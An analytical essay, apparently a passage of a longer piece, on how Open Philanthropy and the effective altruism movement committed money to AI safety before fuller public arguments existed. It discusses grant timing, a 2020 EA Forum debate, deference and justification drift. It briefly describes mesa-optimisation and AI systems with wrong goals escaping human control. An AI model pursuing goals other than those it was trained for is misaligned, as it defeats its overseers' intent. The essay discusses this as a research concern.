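AI's share of giving peaked in 2017 and 2019, the same years as the dollar amounts, and both peaks came before the 2020 texts. Karnofsky's figures for 2017 add up to roughly $230 million, including about $90 million for GiveWell's charities, and AI's $40 million was about 17% of the total. If Open Philanthropy gave between $200 million and $300 million in each of the next three years, AI's share was 3% to 6% in 2018 and 2020 and between 21% and 32% in 2019.

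For the movement as a whole, shares make the commitment look even earlier, because with Elon Musk's gift included, AI's share in 2015 was already close to its share in 2019. Musk, who made the largest AI gift that year, pledged it seven months before Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, published its overview. But adding Musk and the other donors whose gifts we can date lowers C(d) for March 2020 from 58% to around half, mainly because MIRI received two large gifts in 2021.

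Later changes to the grant records have the opposite effect. Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021), which asked users to predict Open Philanthropy's AI total for 2021, resolved in February 2022 at $64.1 million. The reconstruction gives about $80 million. The lower figure would leave only about $5 million for everything except CSET, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the year's fellowships, so Open Philanthropy had probably not yet announced all its grants. If $64 million were right, C(d) would rise to about 63% for *The Precipice* and to at least 72% for Carlsmith.

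Publication dates are harder to correct. One Forum commenter recalled that staff at key organisations had already moved on from the classic arguments by the summer of 2017. If we date the newer arguments to that summer, C(d) is between 5% and 23%, and most of the money came after the reasons for it. But this is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show how complete those arguments were. Even if it is accurate, it bears only on whether insiders had good reasons, and people outside those organisations still had nothing to check.

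Decisions also happened earlier than their recorded dates. In his review of 2017, Karnofsky wrote that he tentatively expected to recommend large allocations to long-term work, although less of it was ready to fund. If we count that expectation as a commitment, some of the later money was already committed in early 2018. Dating both arguments and decisions to when they first existed in private would make both earlier, but outsiders could not tell by how much.

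### Why a correlation can't settle it

A more ambitious test would look for a lag between texts and grants. If written arguments bring in money, years with many new texts should come just before years with large grants. If the money comes first, the order should be reversed.

The table in the previous section lists 1, 1, 3, 0, 1, 1 and 2 texts for the years 2014 to 2020. The correlation between these yearly counts and Open Philanthropy's AI grants in the following year is 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between each year's grants and the next year's texts is only 0.08. It looks as if the written arguments came before the money.

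The correlation of 0.53 is worthless as evidence because, with only seven pairs of numbers, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.75 or stronger 5% of the time. Recording CSET's first award in 2018 instead of 2019 would cut the correlation to 0.22. The count also gives *Superintelligence* the same weight as a blog post. Trying five different lags, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 23%, and longer lags leave even fewer pairs to compare.

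More careful coding wouldn't help much, because most of the grants come from one organisation, and its seven annual totals are not independent tests of how donors respond to arguments. Open Philanthropy wrote that its governance spending varied greatly from year to year, depending on how much time staff had and especially on which opportunities they found. A large grant in 2019 may have been made only because a good founder had a proposal ready.

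Forecasts of the totals were similarly uncertain. On Metaculus, 27 forecasters together put the 2021 total at about $50 million, with a one in four chance of it being below $31 million and nearly the same chance of it being above $96 million. If a single year's total could plausibly vary by a factor of three, the effect of a new book would be very hard to see.

### How other causes compare

The gap for AI would not be unusual if Open Philanthropy usually made grants before publishing a careful test of its reasons for them. Karnofsky's review of 2017 suggests it sometimes did.

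Criminal justice reform received about $20 million that year. Much of this work aimed to reduce the number of people in prison, so it mattered whether doing so would increase crime. In a September 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman concluded that reducing imprisonment would probably have no net effect on crime at the margins typical of US policy. Open Philanthropy had already been funding the cause since at least 2016. Karnofsky also believed that its largest grantee in the area had played a significant part in a 2017 Illinois law, which a state body expected to reduce the prison population by 4,000.

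The order was similar for farm animal welfare, which also received about $20 million. Open Philanthropy had been supporting campaigns to stop companies buying eggs from caged hens. By 2017 campaigners had pledges from all of the top 25 US grocers and 16 of the top 20 fast-food chains, and in April that year the programme officer called the pledges a major success. Ajeya Cotra's report on whether cage-free systems are better for hens came out in September. She found that they probably are, because the hens' greater freedom to behave naturally likely outweighs a possible short-term rise in deaths during the change.

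If either report had reached the opposite conclusion, it would have been too late to affect a good deal of the money. At an even pace, Open Philanthropy would have awarded about $27 million to the two causes between January and August 2017. As a rough illustration, if each cause had received $20 million a year from 2016 to 2021, C(d) for each cause's report would be about 28%. The real figure could be higher if substantial grants began before 2016, or lower if the annual amounts grew.

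So it wasn't unusual for Open Philanthropy to commit money before publishing a careful test of the premises behind it. The wait seems to have been longer for AI, where Open Philanthropy had already given at least two-thirds of the money by the time of Carlsmith's report. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Roodman and Cotra each tested one premise while Carlsmith examined an entire case.

Outsiders could also judge the other causes more easily in the meantime. Roodman was reviewing existing evidence on prisons and crime, and a sceptic could have read those studies before Open Philanthropy made its first grant. For AI, someone who distrusted the funder's summary could read *Superintelligence*, a few essays and some scattered criticism.

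Biosecurity may be the fairest comparison, since it too concerns rare disasters whose prevention nobody can observe directly. It received about $15 million in 2017, around $12 million of it in three grants, so, like AI, it depended on a few large awards. Karnofsky mentions no published report from that year testing the premises of either cause. He says staff had completed internal reviews of two programmes, farm animal welfare and AI, and had only started on the rest. By the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy had therefore reviewed its AI grants more thoroughly than its criminal justice grants. But it had published the criminal justice research, and said only that it might later summarise the AI review.

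## Why resources might move before the fuller arguments were written

Open Philanthropy's unpublished review of its AI grants suggests that its staff may have had better reasons for making them than those published at the time. This would help explain why more than half of the AI money went out before the fuller arguments of 2020 and 2021 were written. There are other explanations, and each should have left different evidence.

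| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Insiders had their reasons before the grants, and the later texts largely repeat them |
| Deference | People name an authority when asked why AI matters, and often misjudge what the authority thinks |
| An early bet | Funders start small, admit their doubts and check the case more closely before giving more |
| New evidence | Commitments follow technical results, and the later arguments rely on facts nobody had in 2014 |
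| Motivated reasoning | Interest in AI stays level while one reason replaces another |

Several of these could be true at once. A funder might make an early bet because she trusts someone's private reasoning, for example.

### The exchange of 2020

Members of the movement debated most of these explanations in a question-and-answer thread that Garfinkel opened on the EA Forum in 2020. An anonymous participant asked him whether the movement had been overconfident about AI, nobody had examined the arguments properly, or everyone had deferred to everyone else.

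Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", but he wasn't sure what. He remembered that a few years earlier, longtermists had considered AI by far the most urgent problem. They had thought the risk was very high, expected human-level AI to arrive soon and suddenly, and found the existing criticisms weak. Since then, he thought, people had become less confident in these views and their worries about AI had become more varied. He warned that he might be exaggerating.

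He argued that people had made a mistake whichever view was right, because he didn't think the evidence had changed enough over those three years to explain the shift. Either they had been too confident in the older views, or they had gone wrong since. He suspected that too few people had criticised the classic arguments, or adapted them to machine learning, in the years just after *Superintelligence*. He also blamed too much deference, and noted that many less gloomy people had joined. He didn't think these reasons were a full explanation.

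Max_Daniel, another participant, replied that most of this didn't match his memory, though he agreed about the deference and the wider range of concerns. When he began talking to researchers in mid-2016, he could already recognise the main positions of 2020, and none seemed dominant. He didn't recall many people at an AI strategy event around the end of 2017 expecting AI to arrive soon or suddenly. Most people he knew who had a considered view in 2017 still held it. He thought average opinion had shifted mainly because younger people with machine learning backgrounds had joined, and they agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI.

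Rohin Shah, one of the younger researchers Max_Daniel had named, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He also pointed out that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave hadn't started out in machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, and he suspected that all three had moved towards machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Max_Daniel corrected his comment. He then added a quotation from Hanson that counted somewhat against his own account, since Hanson too seemed to have noticed a change in what people feared.

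Both memories may be accurate. Shah had heard people worry that AI might arrive before they could finish a doctorate, and wondered whether this worry was more common in the Bay Area than in Europe. A regional difference is plausible, because support for AI as a cause was much higher in the Bay Area than elsewhere in the 2017 EA Survey.

The participant who proposed looking at concrete things such as grants and career changes wasn't sure that anyone had made a mistake in either. If someone had, people could find and fix the process that led to the decision. Members' average views would be harder to influence, because the movement was growing chaotically and nobody was responsible for those views. The participant suggested encouraging people to defer less, and perhaps creating an official source that kept the best case for and against each view up to date. Jack Malde, who wanted someone to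 investigate what had gone wrong, asked how to get started.

In a note he later added to his answer, Garfinkel allowed that the movement might have made "pretty much the right prioritization decisions" despite serious errors in its thinking. He was less confident that it had put too much into AI safety and governance, because so few people had worked on them in 2017. But he thought people should still be nervous if they had reached the right decisions from badly calibrated views. I think he was right, because the same habits of thought will shape the next decision, and the movement may be less lucky then.

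### How Karnofsky changed his mind

The best evidence about private reasoning comes from Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he posted for Open Philanthropy in September 2016. In it, he describes how he went from criticising MIRI to funding AI safety. His opinion had unusual influence because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave a few key people major weight in choosing causes and grants.

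Karnofsky first heard the arguments in 2007. He accepted that AI might transform society and that a powerful system wouldn't necessarily share human goals. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. By 2012 he thought he had found the most likely counterargument, that people could build AI as a tool that gives advice instead of an agent that acts.

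After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He came to think that many of their colleagues had no concrete reasons for dismissing the subject, and were either uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was that the field was neglecting a problem it could usefully work on.

*Superintelligence* came out the following month. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message much like MIRI's, though clearer, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw didn't convince him, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that he had been wrong to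 expect strong hidden counterarguments.

Karnofsky's reasons therefore came before the grants, as the private-reasoning explanation predicts. Outsiders could easily get the timing wrong. Max_Daniel inferred from the September 2016 post that Karnofsky had changed his mind in the months before it, but Karnofsky says he already considered the risk real in early 2015.

The explanation also predicts that the later texts largely repeat what insiders already thought, but the evidence fits this prediction less well. Karnofsky was persuaded mainly by how experts reacted, and only partly by learning more about the technology. Finding that experts had no good reply ready removed one reason for doubt, but it gave little reason to believe in the danger, because people who have barely considered a question can't be expected to have a detailed refutation. He called his reasons for changing his outlook "difficult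 to summarize and far from conclusive", and said he wouldn't necessarily consider a reader unreasonable for disagreeing. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have had an unpublished equivalent of Carlsmith's report in 2015.

Insiders' thinking was also ahead of what had been published later on. Max_Daniel remembered staff at key organisations moving on from the classic arguments by summer 2017. Dewey published his reservations about some of MIRI's research that summer, but Christiano's post arguing against a sudden leap didn't come out until February 2018. A delay of about half a year is far too short to explain why Ngo's text appeared about three years after the OpenAI grant.

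Other arguments stayed unwritten for longer. Around the time of his 2018 talk, Garfinkel started asking people why they worried about AI. Their reasons were quite varied, and many were ones people wanted to blog about but hadn't.

Even colleagues may not have tested arguments like these much. Max_Daniel had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly off, without ever discussing those views with them. He had also seen people spend dozens of hours on structured conversations meant to help those with different views understand each other, and he thought most of these conversations had failed. Private reasoning could explain a funder's confidence, but it is weaker evidence that the confidence was justified.

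### Second-hand opinions

Max_Daniel also described how people deferred to others' views. In 2016, and to some extent in 2017, they pored over second-hand remarks, which could be a few cryptic words attributed to some supposed authority and passed along by two friends. Even the rumour that OpenAI staff expected advanced AI soon came without their names or any dates. He thought that everyone involved, including himself, would usually have done better to take an online machine learning course, look up the relevant facts or write down their own thoughts.

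As Garfinkel acknowledged, some deference is sensible because experts know more, but it works only if people know what the experts think. He believed that members of the movement had often underestimated how uncertain, and how optimistic, its prominent people were about AI. For example, if an expert gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, people who hear this after a few retellings may think the expert expects it by then.

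In the Forum thread, Garfinkel also said that the classic ideas had become more prominent outside the core AI safety community than inside it. He thought they still had an important influence on effective altruists' priorities and career decisions, although they no longer guided most safety research. If he was right, some people were choosing careers because of arguments that the researchers they hoped to join had largely stopped using.

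Karnofsky's account contains a subtler form of deference. As he came to think better of the effective altruism community, he became more inclined to believe it had thought its arguments through. But one of the main reasons his opinion had improved was that the community had taken AI seriously early. Each step was reasonable, but some of the same evidence counted in favour of the argument twice, once directly and once through the community's reputation. In the Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky wrote that he was now more likely to put weight on arguments that had caught the community's attention, and that he would require less proof that an unusual idea had been neglected rather than refuted.

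Karnofsky also considered whether his social circle had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at Bostrom's institute and who passed on other people's views. Karnofsky thought this had been a relatively minor factor. He may be right, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them.

Deference can't be the whole explanation. People gave Garfinkel differing reasons, but they would probably have given him much the same ones if they were only repeating an authority's opinion. Shah entered the field while rejecting the approach of its best-known organisation, which would have been unlikely if he were only deferring. Deference probably explains more about careers and members' opinions than about the largest grants, because only a few people decided those grants and they talked to the researchers directly.

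### What an early bet can justify

A weak case can still be worth some early money, since the first few researchers in a neglected field probably each achieve more than the hundredth. This reasoning seems to explain why Open Philanthropy made a grant to MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations. Karnofsky was thinking along the same lines in 2015. He had just become convinced of the case for working on AI risk, but worried that *Superintelligence* and Musk's gift had brought it so much attention that it was no longer neglected.

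Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a field has $10 million a year and a funder could add another $10 million. If the case for the field is right, each doubling of its budget does 60 units of good, and if the case is wrong, the money does nothing. The same $10 million would reliably do 2 units of good elsewhere. The funder thinks the case has a 10% chance of being right, so the grant is worth 6 units on average, three times the alternative.

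The first grant would still be worth making if that chance were 4%. But as the field grows, each further $10 million covers a smaller fraction of the cost of doubling it, so the funder needs to be more confident.

| Field's budget before the grant | Good done by $10m if the case is right | Chance needed to match the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 60 | 3% |
| $20 million | 35 | 6% |
| $40 million | 19 | 10% |
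| $80 million | 10 | 20% |

Suppose a careful report would either raise the funder's estimate from 10% to 15% or lower it to 5%, with equal odds. She gains nothing by reading it before the first grant, because she would make that grant even at 5%. When the field has $40 million, her decision depends on the report's conclusion. Reading it first would then gain her about 0.45 units on average, as much good as $2.2 million would do elsewhere.

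A thin case can therefore be excused for the grants of 2015 and 2016 as early bets, but by the same reasoning a funder should have a better case before making grants of $30 million and $55 million. Staff could have read that case privately, and their internal review may have provided it for the $55 million grant. But nothing in the example gives the funder a reason to publish her case, so it could stay missing from the public record even if she was careful.

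The example fails if the 10% is only the chance that AI is dangerous, because the work must also reduce that danger. Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 could have been right that industry mattered but had no way to improve its long-run effects. If early work has a one in five chance of reducing the danger, the 10% becomes 2% and the first grant is worth 1.2 units, less than the alternative. If the work is also equally likely to increase the danger by the same amount, the grant's expected value is zero.

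The case for risky bets also applies poorly to careers. A funder can fail with nine grants out of ten and still do well if the tenth succeeds, but a student can't pursue ten careers. Some people may happily accept those odds for the sake of doing good, but they should know them first.

Judging by Garfinkel's own estimate, people might not have needed much confidence in the risk from AI to move money or careers toward reducing it. In the Forum thread, he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He thought this was low for the field, but still more than enough to justify a lot of work.

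If so, a better argument might change few decisions, and people would have little incentive to write one. A participant called kokotajlod considered writing a defence of the idea of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, but doubted that it would be worth the time. kokotajlod guessed that even if the piece tripled everyone's confidence in a leap, it shouldn't change what people did by more than about 10%. Garfinkel encouraged kokotajlod to write it anyway. He thought that whether to expect a sudden leap was one of the main questions that determined how worried people were, and that the answer should affect how much attention the movement gave to AI. When another participant later asked about the piece, kokotajlod hadn't written it.

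### Did the arguments have to wait for evidence?

Machine learning improved quickly over the period, and this influenced funders. Deep learning and reinforcement learning weakened Karnofsky's hope that people would build advisory tools whose workings they could inspect. Both methods seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reached its results, and reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

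The new results help explain why money moved towards AI. But they explain why the fuller arguments came later only if the people writing those arguments needed the results, which Garfinkel doubted. He pointed out that machine learning had already largely overtaken the older, hand-programmed kind of AI when *Superintelligence* came out. Many of the arguments for gradual progress that had since changed people's minds could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some had. Carlsmith also did not need an experiment to separate his premises and give each a probability.

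Arguments often look obvious once someone has written them, so Garfinkel may have made the delay seem less excusable than it was. Some arguments could not have been made in 2016 because they relied on later developments. By 2020, Max_Daniel was meeting people who argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, was evidence that transformative AI would come soon.

Researchers also hoped for evidence about a newer concern called mesa-optimisation, in which a system learns to pursue goals other than the one its training rewards. The usual analogy is to humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who care about many other things. One participant in the thread called this among the best current arguments for AI risk, but she wished someone would state it more crisply and hoped that more powerful systems might provide early demonstrations.

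The direction of the shift also fits this explanation poorly. Garfinkel remembered people becoming less alarmed while AI kept improving. He thought they had grown more optimistic partly because they knew how machine learning differs from older AI, but they could have known this in 2014. New results probably explain part of the early growth in funding and some of the later claims about timing, but I doubt they explain why a careful, premise-by-premise account of the danger took until 2020 or 2021.

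### Repaired arguments or new excuses?

Justification drift occurs when interest in AI stays constant while the reasons for it change. Garfinkel compared it to a car's "check engine" light, which is a reason to look for a fault but doesn't prove there is one. The drift may reflect motivated reasoning, in which people are attached to a conclusion and pick up whatever argument currently supports it.

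When a reason for a belief is refuted, confidence in that belief should usually fall. Suppose someone thinks there are two independent ways AI could cause a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. Together they give a 19% chance. If a critic refutes one of them, the estimate should drop to 10% and stay there until someone finds another reason. If their confidence never drops, that suggests it didn't depend much on the refuted reason.

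But people also repair arguments, in science as elsewhere. A participant called SammyDMartin suggested that the classic arguments were vague and that later writers filled in the details. On this view, a machine can indeed be highly capable and still have bad goals, and many goals would lead it to seek power, but people were wrong to treat these points as the whole case. Garfinkel agreed that both points were sound, but thought many writers had treated them as nearly enough to establish a high risk.

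The later arguments about accidents mostly look like repairs to the earlier ones. Christiano, Ngo and Carlsmith all kept the central idea that people might lose control of powerful systems with the wrong goals, and none of them needed a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Garfinkel thought the old and new arguments shared this core, but wasn't sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous case. He admitted that he would probably still feel there was something to it even if the newer arguments had major problems too, but someone who had kept the same conclusion while their reasons for it changed would feel much the same.

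His own confidence fell about tenfold when he stopped believing the classic arguments, as we should expect from someone responding to reasons. AI's unchanged position at the top of 80,000 Hours' list is harder to interpret. A problem with a large lead can stay first even after a big drop in its estimated risk, so the ranking might have stayed the same whether or not 80,000 Hours was reasoning well.

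The community's reasons may also have changed because newcomers brought different ones. If so, and if Max_Daniel was right that few individuals had changed their minds, nobody would have swapped one justification for another to protect a conclusion. But newcomers can't account for all of the change, because Garfinkel had spoken to technical researchers who once feared a sudden leap and now feared accidents for other reasons.

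The argument from war is the most likely case of drift. Garfinkel thought his own shift in emphasis towards it might have been sensible but was still something of a warning sign. Near the end of the thread, a participant observed that people seemed to have come up with war as an additional reason to work on AI, rather than finding it by researching the best ways to prevent war. In reply, Garfinkel defended AI policy careers in government but didn't say whether anyone had compared AI work with other ways to prevent war.

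Open Philanthropy can answer this suspicion better than most individuals can, because its staff had already listed the use of AI for war among their main concerns in August 2015. The policy grants of 2019 and 2021 therefore didn't need a new justification. Someone who entered the field to prevent accidents, and later stayed because she wanted to prevent war, would have to ask whether she would have chosen to work on AI at all if preventing war had been her original goal.
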